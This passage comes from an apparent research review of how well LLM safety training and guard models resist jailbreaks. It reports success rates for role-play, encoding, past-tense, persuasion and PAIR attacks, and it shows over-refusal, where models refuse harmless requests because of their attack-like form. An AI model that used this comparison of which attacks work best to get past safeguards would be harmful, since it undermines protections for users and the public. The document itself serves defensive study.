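These studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Different attacks seem to stop a model from refusing in different ways. Persona and role-play attacks mostly weaken the link between recognising harm and refusing, and Zhao and colleagues found the same for many template-based jailbreaks. Persuasion and rewriting can weaken the recognition itself. All of this evidence comes from small open-weight models, because the researchers needed access to activations. It may not hold for the largest commercial models, particularly those that reason before they answer.

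There is also evidence that models represent jailbreaks differently from harmless prompts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that activations clearly separated jailbreaks from benign prompts in all eight models tested, and *GUARD-SLM* (2026) reports similar differences among benign prompts, direct harmful requests and nine categories of attack. These findings are compatible with the others, since an attack can have a distinctive style without triggering a refusal. The eight models in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* included base models, which have had no safety training, so safety training can't explain the separation in those models.

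### What the accounts predict

The accounts overlap, but they lead to different expectations:

| Account | Known attack, reworded | New attack family | Harmless request in an attack's form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competing objectives | Works if the same conflict remains and training has not settled it | Works if it creates a conflict that training has not settled | Answered, because nothing conflicts with safety |
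| Mismatched generalisation | Refused if training covered similar inputs | Works if the model can read it and training did not cover it | Answered if the model can read it |
| Weight change (Jain and colleagues) | Refused if it still triggers the learned change | Works if it does not trigger the change | Answered, because the change stays quiet |
| Shortcut (Wang and colleagues) | Refused while the surface cue remains, however slight the change that removes it | Works if it lacks the cue | Refused if it contains the cue |

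All four explanations allow a new kind of attack to succeed, so another successful jailbreak does little to decide between them. The useful tests are those in which the researchers knew the training data beforehand. Jain and colleagues left some task symbols out of safety training, and those symbols got past it. Wang and colleagues also knew their refusal data, and their models refused direct requests but failed on kinds of attack that the data didn't contain. Both results support the general idea of mismatched generalisation, but they don't show how far an input must be from the training data before refusals stop.

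The claim that an attack works only if the model can read it has been tested less. Wei and colleagues found support for it using encoded prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but their evidence comes from one attack and two models that differ in many ways.

Results on rewording favour the shortcut account. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense version of a request worked far more often than an ordinary paraphrase, even though a model trained on English has seen plenty of past-tense text. The model may well have learned to treat a blunt present-tense question as a cue to refuse. Mismatched generalisation could also explain the result if safety training contained too few harmful questions in the past tense. That may be true, but inferring it from the attack's success would be circular.

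The clearest test between the accounts is to put harmless requests in an attack's form, because only the shortcut account predicts that the model will refuse some of them for their form alone. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that Wei and colleagues put in role-plays from a jailbreak-sharing site, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. It also refused a harmless request in the same role-plays, and other attacks still worked on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused most harmless instructions in unusual image forms. Both models seem to have learned to refuse based on the form itself. A model like that can resist every rewording of a known attack, because the rewordings all share the form, without getting better at recognising harm in a new form.

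## Which training methods carry over to attacks left out of training?

Ordinary refusal training carries over poorly to kinds of attack outside its data. Three other approaches have done much better: training models to reason about a request before answering, making harmful answers less likely whatever the request looks like, and training models to withstand simulated attacks on their internal states. Nearly all the evidence comes from small open-weight models and published attacks, and some of the models that improved most also refused many more harmless requests.

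Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for very different tests, so these results are easy to overstate. A tester can leave out a harmful request, such as the stop sign question, but train on the same attack applied to other requests, as in the past-tense repair. Or they can leave out one variant of an attack, such as the film script, and train on another, such as the road crew story. Only a held-out family test, in which training contains no example of the attack family, shows whether a method carries over to a new kind of attack.

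### Adding one family at a time

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) includes an unusually clear held-out family test. It uses AlphaSteer, an existing method that leaves a model's weights alone and instead adjusts its activations as it runs, so that jailbreaks trigger a refusal. The researchers trained AlphaSteer on Mistral 7B with examples from one attack family, then two, three and all six. They scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 100:

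| Attack family | One family in training | Two | Three | All six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added strings (GCG) | 8.8 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 35.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Altered templates (GPTFuzz) | 27.1 | 24.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Prompts refined by a model (PAIR) | 38.5 | 37.5 | 35.7 | 7.8 |
| Prompts refined by a model (TAP) | 41.3 | 38.4 | 36.7 | 7.2 |
| Examples of compliance (few-shot) | 18.8 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 6.8 |

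All scores below 9 are for attack families included in training, and all scores above 16 are for families left out. Training on two more families lowered the PAIR score by less than 3 points, while training on PAIR and the other remaining families lowered it by another 28. The training evidently protected against the attacks it included but did little against others. This fits Kirch and colleagues' finding that the internal signs of success for nine attacks were poor predictors of success on a tenth.

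The test covers one small model and adds the attack families to training in only one order. PAIR and TAP work in much the same way, with a second language model repeatedly rewriting the prompt. The test added both at the same time, so the table can't show whether training on one would have protected against the other.

### Learning from one example of an attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that some attacks will get through and try to block them soon afterwards. Their strongest method has four steps:

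1. The developer notices at least one successful example of an attack.
2. A language model summarises how the example works and writes about 1,000 imitations aimed at various harmful requests.
3. The developer fine-tunes a guard model on the example, the imitations and a similar number of harmless prompts.
4. The developer sets the guard's threshold so that the whole system refuses about as often as it did before.

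The protection comes from guard models outside the main model, as it does in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, so the result doesn't show that safety training itself has improved.

Peng and colleagues tried this with six attack strategies on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. With one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered variants. These are relative reductions, so a 50% success rate would fall to about 0.2% on the new attacks and 3.2% on the altered variants.

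Attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time, averaged over both test sets, when the guard was trained on the full set of imitations, compared with 12% when it was trained on repeated copies of the observed attacks. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to match, also did well on the original strategies but lost much more of its advantage on the variants.

Peng and colleagues call the altered variants out-of-distribution, but each belongs to a strategy that the guard saw in training. The encoded requests used a different code, and the requests hidden inside a document used a different sort of document. The most ambitious variant encoded the user's messages in a strategy that leads up to a harmful request over several messages, but encoding was also one of the six training strategies. On the five-level scale, these are modified variants and new combinations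 of known attacks. The researchers kept these variants and the harmful requests used in testing out of training, but they did not leave out a whole family, so the 93.6% is not evidence about new families. Training a guard on five of the strategies and testing it on the sixth would provide some evidence, and anybody could do this because the benchmark is public.

Over-refusal barely rose in a test on ordinary messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. But the harmless training examples came from the same collection, and almost none of those messages look like a jailbreak. The guard's training never required it to tell harmful encoded questions from harmless ones, so it could have learned to block anything in the form of an attack. That would explain the good results on variants, but the guard would then also block an encoded question about how road crews replace stop signs. Testing it on a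 few harmless requests in each attack's form would have shown whether it does this.

Rapid response is still a sensible way to limit repeated misuse, but it depends on quickly noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

### Reasoning about the request

If a refusal-trained model reacts to surface features, one remedy is to train it to work out what the user is requesting before it replies. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the shortcut explanation, did this. They gave GPT-4o plain harmful requests, with guidelines to reason in steps, criticise its own reasoning and rate the safety of its approach from 0 to 1. Other models checked the results and kept only those that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. The researchers then trained a model to produce the same reasoning and refusal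 without the guidelines, and to show users only the final answer.

They used the same Llama 3.1 starting models and harmful requests as in their refusal-training experiment. The data contained no attack prompts, so the test left out all five families in full. These are the success rates after each kind of training:

| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
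| Collected jailbreaks | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Self Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

This is probably the best evidence that the kind of training matters as well as what it covers, because the harmful requests were the same and the starting models had no earlier safety training to confuse the result. However, the carry-over was very uneven. Reasoning almost eliminated the first two attacks, but persuasion still worked about two times in five. The PAIR figures can't be compared with the others because PAIR made at least 60 attempts per request and needed only one success.

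Wang and colleagues then reduced the PAIR rates to 14% and 4% by adding an instruction at the time of use to stay careful even in imagined situations. They wrote it after seeing that most of the successful attacks relied on invented roles or scenarios, so PAIR was effectively no longer an unseen attack, although the training data had never included examples of it. The same objection would apply to their suggestion of adding guidelines about historical context and user intent to counter past-tense and persuasion attacks.

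Reasoning alone was not always enough. In a smaller experiment on an 8B model, step-by-step reasoning lowered the success rate of Self Cipher from 50% to 2.5%, but lowered the success rate of the collected jailbreaks only from 31.5% to 30%. Adding self-criticism brought the rate for the collected jailbreaks down to 11%, and requiring the answer to follow from the safety rating brought it to 4.5%. Without that requirement, a model could rate its own draft as extremely unsafe and then give the harmful answer anyway. Zhao and colleagues found this gap between recognising harm and refusing in activations, and here it appears in the model's written output.

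The advantage was smaller on Llama 3 8B, which already had Meta's safety training. Reasoning reduced the success rate of past-tense attacks from 21% to 6%, but that of persuasion attacks only from 32% to 26%. The persuasion test had 50 requests, so successes fell from 16 to 13, which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues also tested coding, mathematics and tool use, and the average scores were slightly higher than after refusal training. These tests would detect a general loss of ability, but not a tendency to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how road crews take down damaged signs.

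### Reasoning with a wider range of requests

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, used shorter reasoning and more varied requests. Their method, Safety Chain-of-Thought, trains a model to summarise what the user wants, check it against eight categories of harm, and then refuse or answer. The training data included nearly 5,000 harmful requests rewritten in slang, unusual dialects and persuasive contexts such as role-play, as well as harmless requests with the same kind of reasoning.

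The researchers tested it with 26 attacks, and nearly all succeeded at most 5% of the time. But training had covered slang, dialect, role-play and several types of persuasion, and the examples that guided the rewriting came from the same benchmark as many of the test attacks. For these attacks, the researchers had left out particular wordings but not the kind of attack. Other attacks, including translation and searches for strings to add to a prompt, had no counterpart in the training.

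A better test of carry-over appears among the experiments in which Yang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. One version had reasoning but no rewritten requests, so its training omitted every attack family. Another had the rewritten requests with refusals but no reasoning. The differences were largest for translated requests to Llama 3.1 8B and added strings on Mistral 7B:

| Training | Malayalam, Llama | Tamil, Llama | Added strings, Mistral |
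| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 38% | 34% | 89% |
| Rewritten requests, no reasoning | 25% | 23% | 88% |
| Plain requests, reasoning | 11% | 6% | 50% |
| Rewritten requests, reasoning | 3% | 2% | 38% |

Training on reasoning about plain requests helped more against these unseen attacks than training on rewritten requests, and training on both helped most. All three trained versions kept the success rate of every other attack to 13% or less, which left little room for differences between them. Attacks that restrict the style of a reply or forbid refusals succeeded no more than 2% of the time even when the rewritten requests were removed from training, so the results don't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that removing them notably weakened the defence against such attacks.

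Low attack success rates are also weaker evidence that a training method works when the attacks are easy to stop. Adding safety instructions to Mistral's prompt, without any training, cut the success rate of role-play attacks from 72% to between 8% and 17%, depending on the instructions. The success rate of attacks that prescribed how the reply should begin fell from 92% to 4% or less.

Safety Chain-of-Thought lowered scores on two tests of general ability by at most about 3 percentage points, but these tests don't measure over-refusal. A version trained without the harmless requests blocked almost every attack but scored zero on both tests, apparently because it had learned to refuse everything.

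### Recovering from unsafe reasoning

A model that reasons before answering can also reason its way to a harmful answer. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains models that already write long chains of reasoning to recover from their own mistakes.

While the model reasons about a request, a guard model checks the text and flags the point at which it becomes unsafe. The training program cuts the reasoning there and stores the text up to that point. Later it makes the model continue from the stored text, and rewards it if the final answer is safe. For harmless requests, it rewards the model only if the answer is safe and not a refusal. As the model changes, newer mistakes replace the oldest ones in the store, so the model trains on the kinds of mistakes it currently makes.

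The training used 1,500 plain harmful requests and 1,500 harmless ones. It included no attack prompts, so the added training left out whole families. Zhang and colleagues compared Self-ReSET with the same reinforcement learning without the stored mistakes. Two of their four sets of jailbreaks, with scores converted to the share of unsafe answers, gave these results:

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | Fortress | Over-refusal |
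| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, original | 51.9% | 50.4% | 8.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 29.5% | 33.6% | 4.8% |
| Self-ReSET | 8.7% | 17.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 44.0% | 51.1% | 1.2% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 17.2% | 37.3% | 1.5% |
| Self-ReSET | 4.9% | 22.8% | 3.6% |

The improvement is large. Over-refusal stayed low on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, and fell on the first model. Rewarding helpful answers to harmless requests probably caused much of that drop, since over-refusal also fell with reinforcement learning alone.

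Some of the plain training requests came from WildJailbreak, which also supplied one of the tests, so the harmful topics in that test may have been more familiar to the model than those in Fortress. This could partly explain why Self-ReSET did less well on Fortress. Fortress may also contain harder attacks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test, using reasoning that introduced a harmful aim gradually and made it look less serious than it was. This makes recovery harder because a model has to detect a mistake before it can correct it. Before training, the two R1-distilled models, based on Qwen and Llama, almost never recovered. With Self-ReSET, they recovered in 23.5% and 37% of cases, far more often than with most of the other methods.

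Developers also train their own models to reason about safety. In deliberative alignment, for instance, OpenAI teaches its reasoning models to consider written safety rules before they answer. Yang and colleagues consider it similar to their own method, and note that later studies still jailbroke advanced reasoning models. Without the developer's training data, outsiders can't tell whether such a model refused an attack because it reasoned that the request was harmful or because it had been trained on similar examples.

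### Making harmful answers less likely

Refusal training and reasoning both depend on how the model interprets the request. Another approach focuses on the answer, which may be nearly the same however someone disguises the question. Whether someone asks the stop sign question through a story or a coded message, a helpful reply will mention the same few tools.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, a separate group at Tsinghua University, trained models to make harmful answers less likely. They used 100 requests from HarmBench, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, as well as 1,000 ordinary conversations. Their method, Safe Unlearning, adds together three penalties. One falls as refusals become more likely, and another keeps the model good at ordinary conversation. The unlearning penalty, in simplified form, is

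penalty = log(1 + r^β)

where r is the probability the model now gives to the harmful answer divided by the probability it gave before training, and β is a positive setting. At the start r is 1 and the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. As the harmful answer becomes less likely, r approaches zero and so does the penalty. The pressure to change also fades, so the training does not keep pushing after it has done its work.

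The group also tested Circuit Breaker, a method that other researchers had developed. It compares the model's activations for a harmful answer before and after training, using

penalty = max(0, cos(old activations, new activations))

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the activations away from those that used to produce harmful text.

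All the methods used the same 100 harmful requests and no attack prompts. The researchers then tested them on 100 other HarmBench requests, so they left out both the requests and the attack families. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest:

| Model and training | Handwritten jailbreaks | Added strings | PAIR | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary conversations only | 74.2% | 87% | 73% | 2.8% |
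| Mistral 7B, refusals | 27.3% | 84% | 65% | 5.6% |
| Mistral 7B, Circuit Breaker | 7.4% | 1% | 19% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Safe Unlearning | 1.7% | 5% | 26% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary conversations only | 67.8% | 73% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals | 54.3% | 68% | 69% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Circuit Breaker | 3.9% | 3% | 7% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 29.6% |

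The paper's main claim is that Safe Unlearning cut attack success rates on unseen data from over 70% to under 10%. That fairly describes most attacks, but PAIR still succeeded 26% of the time on Mistral and 15% on Llama. The starting rates may also be too high, because the comparison models had extra training on ordinary conversations, which can weaken a model's existing safety training. This doesn't affect the comparison with training on refusals, which used the same conversations as Safe Unlearning and did far worse.

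Safe Unlearning raised over-refusal by about 4 percentage points on Mistral but by more than 25 on Llama, so part of its success on Llama may come from refusing more of everything. Circuit Breaker protected Llama better against PAIR with hardly any extra refusals. Zhang and colleagues suggest also training on harmless requests that look dangerous. That should help, but XSTest would then be a weaker test of over-refusal if the added requests resembled its questions.

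The group calls the spread from trained to untrained requests a ripple effect. Harmful answers on different subjects share steps and phrases, and the models' activations for them lie close together, so making some less likely also affects the others. Generally, the methods that most reduced the probability of harmful answers gave the best protection. One was a form of preference training, which teaches a model to favour refusal over the harmful answer. When its setting allowed a large change in probabilities, the PAIR attack succeeded 25% of the time on Mistral and 14% on Llama, compared with 41% and 48% under a more cautious setting. But allowing the larger change also raised over-refusal to 24.4% and 35.6%, so the lower probability of harmful answers doesn't fully explain the better protection.

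"Unlearning" is arguably the wrong word for this training's effect, because the trained models may have kept the harmful knowledge and lost only the tendency to use it in harmful answers. They gave detailed answers to at least 97 of 100 harmless questions related to the harmful material, so much of the underlying knowledge must have remained. They also became much less likely to begin a harmful answer with an agreeable phrase, though they still began ordinary answers that way.

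The approach works less well when a request has no typical harmful answer that training can make unlikely. PAIR often succeeded with requests for persuasive articles, which a model can write in many ways. In another test covering more kinds of harm, the ripple effect was also weaker for subtle bias and for requests whose harm depended on context or policy.

Wei and colleagues found that their encoding attack worked much better when the reply was encoded too. Training that makes an answer unlikely in plain English might not make it unlikely in encoded form, and low success rates on attacks that leave the reply in English can't show whether it does. It would be useful to test attacks that change the form of the answer as well as the prompt.

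### Simulating attacks inside the model

*Steering Beyond the Support* also proposes a remedy for the failure of AlphaSteer on unseen families. Instead of collecting more attacks, the researchers simulate what an attack might do to a model's activations. The training has two alternating parts:

1. Starting from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, an automatic search finds directions in which they could move towards a jailbroken state. It uses no attack prompts.
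2. A small steering component learns to push these simulated states back towards refusal, while leaving the activations of harmless requests as they were.

The first part then searches for new states that the improved component can't handle. This is adversarial training, in which a defence trains against an opponent that keeps adapting to it. Here the opponent changes activations instead of words.

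The researchers tested the method on three models against six well-known attack families left out of training. Attack success rates were mostly below 5%. As training went on, the simulated states covered more of the region occupied by real jailbreaks, which supports the researchers' explanation of why the method works. They report that responses to ordinary requests stay largely unchanged, but this is too vague to compare with an over-refusal rate.

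This result is promising because the defence does not need anyone to discover an attack first. But its attack success rates are not directly comparable with the AlphaSteer scores, which measured how harmful the answers were rather than how often an attack succeeded.

The steering component is also limited because it has to change jailbroken activations and leave harmless ones alone, which is possible only if the two differ. The code attack studied by Chua and colleagues already resembled a harmless request in both its harm signal and its refusal signal. If the component could not distinguish a new attack from harmless requests at all, it would have to let the attack through or interfere with harmless requests as well.

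### Which methods can be compared?

The success rates of different methods can be compared only if the models, requests and attacks match. Zhang and colleagues made the broadest matched comparison, using the same 100 harmful requests to train with several methods, and found that Safe Unlearning and Circuit Breaker clearly beat training on refusals. Wang and colleagues found that training on reasoning also beat training on refusals. In a separate experiment, Self-ReSET beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 3,000 prompts. None of these experiments shows whether reasoning is better than unlearning, or whether either is better than simulated internal states.

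Comparing PAIR's success rates across papers would be misleading, because the papers started from different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. PAIR succeeded 68% of the time after the reasoning training by Wang and colleagues and never after that by Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues started from Meta's safety-trained version, on which PAIR was earlier reported to succeed only 19% of the time. Wang and colleagues started from a version with no safety training, and after ordinary refusal training PAIR succeeded on it 96% of the time.

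Two papers report conflicting results for Circuit Breaker, also called representation rerouting. Wang and colleagues found that persuasion succeeded against a released Llama 3 8B version only 4% of the time, compared with 26% for their own reasoning method. Yang and colleagues found that one type of persuasion, based on misrepresentation, succeeded against a Llama 3.1 8B version 35% of the time, compared with 5% for the original model. The papers used different models and different persuasive prompts, and either difference might explain the conflict.

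An attack left out of an experiment's training may still be familiar to a model that had safety training beforehand, so a new method might succeed by reviving what the model had already learned about that attack. This matters least for the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, which began with models that had no safety training. That experiment produced the weakest results on persuasion and PAIR.

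## Do benchmark scores show resistance to new attacks or familiarity with old ones?

Benchmark scores mostly measure how a model handles known kinds of attack, which is useful but isn't evidence that the model would resist a new kind. Researchers have tried to address this with private prompts and new harmful requests, and scores often change when they do. But the new material has differed from the old in its wording, its requests or even its task, and hardly ever in how the attacks work.

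The worry is contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test material or something very close to it. A developer might have trained the model on the stop sign question itself, on the exact road crew story that a benchmark uses to present it, or on many other stories of that sort. Replacing the question with one about forging a bus pass removes only the first kind of familiarity. Rewriting the story removes the second. Neither change removes the third, because the request is still disguised as a story.

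### A benchmark of known attacks

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (Maple et al., 2026) acknowledges this limit. All its attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions. The researchers implemented twelve attacks but reported results for eleven, because their judge couldn't handle the twelfth.

They tested eight open-weight models, chosen mainly by number of downloads. Three are small, including Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and five are larger, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each model received 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 areas of harm, first in plain form and then transformed by the attacks. The main measure is

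Resilience Gap = safe-response rate at baseline − safe-response rate under attack

where the baseline is the plain request. Averaged over the eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the Resilience Gap was 7.57 percentage points.

The average doesn't describe any of the models well. The three small ones had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero, so as a group they did about as well with the attacks as without them. The figure for the small models may also be too high. Maple and colleagues chose the attack settings that worked best on three development models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, and one attack used Qwen to write its prompts. They noticed the overlap between the development and test models only after running the tests.

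The kinds of attack differed almost as much as the models:

| Kind of attack | Mean unsafe-response rate |
| --- | --- |
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas (the request sits inside a structured format) | 32.8% |
| Encodings, direct demands to drop the rules, and two kinds of perturbation | 12.0% to 14.9% |
| No attack | 11.08% |

Several well-known kinds of attack therefore worked only slightly better than a plain request. But role-play, one of the oldest and most widely shared kinds, worked best. Evidently, a model can still be vulnerable to an attack that its developer had the chance to train against.

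The Resilience Gap also needs to be read with the baseline, because a model that answers every harmful request has a gap of zero, and so does one that refuses them all. Contamination can move the gap in either direction. The 264 requests come from a public practice set, so a developer could have trained a model to refuse them in plain form, which would lower the baseline rate of unsafe responses and make the gap look worse. Training on the same kinds of attack would make it look better.

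### How far the judge can be trusted

The benchmark's judge is a group of language models. On responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues tuned it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, which tends to produce false alarms, and they acknowledge that both error rates are above their target.

Those published error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, so they can't be used to correct its scores. By the formula for measured rates given earlier, a judge with those error rates would mark 37.9% of a perfectly safe model's responses unsafe, yet the benchmark's averages were 11% and 19%. The judge must have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the labelled responses, perhaps because the benchmark produced more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

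A change in the judge's errors could look like a change in the models' safety. Suppose the true rate of unsafe responses was 5% both with and without attacks, and the judge caught 83.6% of them. A rise in its false alarm rate from about 7% to 15% would produce the whole 7.57-point gap. Such a rise is plausible, since attacks often lead to strange replies that are hard to judge. But if the judge's error rates were the same in both conditions, the measured gap would be smaller than the true gap, because the errors would pull the two measured rates together.

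The results by area of harm fit either explanation. At baseline, the unsafe rate ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes (three responses out of 192) to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, all eleven areas fell between 14.78% and 22.66%. Maple and colleagues suggest that the rates moved closer together because attacks had more refusals to overcome in the areas where models normally refuse most. This is reasonable, but a judge that wrongly flagged a similar share of odd replies in every area would also bring the rates closer together.

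The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark. The fall to 7.57 isn't evidence of progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

### Models that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative Resilience Gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the plain requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a small positive gap of 3.3 points. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons but say their results can't distinguish between them.

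The models may be robust, but robustness alone would explain a gap near zero better than a negative one. A model that judged every request by its content and ignored the disguise would refuse the disguised version about as often as the plain one.

The models may have misunderstood some of the transformed requests. This could well explain part of the low success of encodings, but it seems a less likely explanation for role-play, which a large model should easily understand. The judge may also have failed to decode harmful replies and counted them as safe.

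The models may instead have recognised the attacks and refused whatever request was inside, as Claude v1.3 did with familiar role-plays. If so, the negative gaps reflect familiarity with old attacks and provide almost no evidence about new ones. Maple and colleagues may separate the two kinds of refusal in future work. Putting harmless requests through the same eleven attacks would help greatly.

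How they selected the requests could also have contributed. They began with about 12,000 public prompts, ran them on 12 models, and kept only those for which the judge flagged at least two responses as unsafe. Among these they favoured prompts that most models handled safely. Each request therefore got into the benchmark partly because its plain wording had drawn a couple of unsafe responses, or because the judge had wrongly flagged a couple of safe ones. An attack changes that wording and can remove whatever made it work.

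Chance could also explain the smaller gaps. Each model's baseline comes from 264 responses, so for a model with an unsafe rate near the 11% average, random variation could move the baseline by nearly four percentage points in either direction.

### Public and private prompts

If models have merely become familiar with public benchmarks, they should do worse on prompts that nobody has published. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested this on ten guard models, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of Young's.

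Part of this kind of drop comes from the mix of prompts. Over a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 private ones. A guard model that passes nearly everything gets credit for the harmless prompts, so it looks much better on the public set even if it catches no more attacks there. The fairer comparison uses harmful prompts alone. Young doesn't report this directly, but the paper's totals are enough to work it out to within a few points:

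| Guard model | All public prompts correct | All private prompts correct | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful private prompts caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

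(The last two columns are ranges because the results for the ten harmless private prompts are unknown. The paper's counts by source also add up to 100 more prompts than its stated total, which the calculation uses.)

According to the paper, LlamaGuard 3 8B lost 26.2 points, but the whole loss could be due to the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each. Qwen3Guard's loss is real, because the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from nine in ten to about one in three.

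The model's results on the public and private prompts may differ because it had seen the public ones before. But the private prompts also differ in wording, in what they request and in how hard they are to classify. Young's example of a public prompt asks for a script that hijacks people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In the private example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. That request is far less obviously harmful, and a real vendor might well send it.

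These prompts don't seem to use a new method of attack, however. Most present a request as research or corporate business, and Young describes these as framings that attackers already use. In the stop sign example, the nearest equivalent would be a message from someone who claims to run a road maintenance firm. That would be a variation on a known kind of attack, or perhaps just a harder request.

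The public prompts themselves suggest that difficulty matters a great deal. Averaged over the guard models, the share of harmful prompts missed was as follows:

| Prompts | Harmful prompts missed |
| --- | --- |
| Public, plain harmful requests (by category) | 8–24% |
| Public, two collections of jailbreaks | 45–46% |
| Private, presented as research | 74% |
| Private, presented as business | 87% |

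The jailbreaks in the second row were as public as the plain requests in the first, and one of the two collections dates from 2022 and 2023, but the models missed far more of the jailbreaks. Contamination therefore can't be the only cause of differences this large, although it may explain some of Qwen3Guard's drop. Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination and that the private prompts may favour styles that seemed likely to succeed.

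In another test in the same study, Young gave Qwen3Guard seven different templates of instructions for classifying prompts, and its accuracy varied by only one point. Young took this as a sign that the model understood harm and did not merely match patterns. But all seven templates were used with the same test prompts, and a model can be insensitive to the wording of its instructions while still depending heavily on surface features of the prompts it classifies.

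A guard model can perform poorly even if its performance drops little on private prompts, so Young's recommendation to judge guard models mainly by this drop would be a mistake if taken literally. A model that guessed at random would show no drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and failed to pass about a third of the harmless ones. In about 11% of cases, it wrote a substantive reply instead of a verdict.

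### New requests with the same attacks

Xu and colleagues checked for contamination in another way. In their tests, OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much harder to jailbreak than earlier models. Since most of the requests came from HarmBench, a public benchmark, the newer models might have seen them in training. The researchers therefore built a new set of harmful requests, filtered to have little overlap with HarmBench in words or meaning, and repeated their tests.

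The two best newer models had an average attack success rate 40.2 percentage points lower than that of the older models on HarmBench, and 36.0 points lower on the new requests. The comparison includes only two older models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Xu and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement is real.

The new set changed the requests but kept the same 13 attacks, five of which dated from 2023, before either of the two newer models came out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these two models had not simply memorised HarmBench's questions, but it can't show whether they had learned to resist harmful requests in general or only attacks like these. Xu and colleagues give much of the credit to red-teaming, which often means finding attacks and training on them, so the models could have both really improved and become familiar with known attacks.

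The comparison also looks weaker with more models in it. Xu and colleagues tested four older and five newer models on both sets of requests, and the averages over all 13 attacks are roughly these:

| Models | HarmBench | New requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B | 60% | 59% |
| o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 23% |
| All four older models | 55% | 48% |
| All five newer models | 40% | 43% |

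With every model included, the newer models' advantage falls from about 15 points on HarmBench to about 6 on the new requests. The attacks worked less well on the older models with the new requests than with HarmBench's, and slightly better on the newer ones. If the new requests were simply easier or harder, both groups' results would probably have moved in the same direction. Some familiarity with HarmBench among the newer models would explain the pattern, but so might many other differences between the groups.

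These numbers are uncertain. The success rates on the new set nearly all come in steps of two percentage points, which suggests that it has only about 50 requests. Two of the paper's tables also give different results for the same tests. Qwen2.5 7B averages 62% on the new requests in one and 52% in the other, and using the second table throughout would reduce the 36.0 figure to about 32. The division by age is also doubtful, because Xu and colleagues describe the older models as released before HarmBench, but HarmBench came out in early 2024 and Qwen2.5, one of those models, came out that September.

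The success rates of individual attacks can also change a lot while the average stays stable. ReNeLLM, an attack that hides a rewritten request inside an ordinary-looking task, succeeded on 79.5% of the HarmBench requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but on 36% of the new ones. GPTFuzzer, which alters existing jailbreak templates, rose from 1% to 18%. Neither change is likely to be due to chance alone, even with 50 requests. The choice of requests evidently affects how well an attack works, so comparing two sets of requests doesn't test memory alone.

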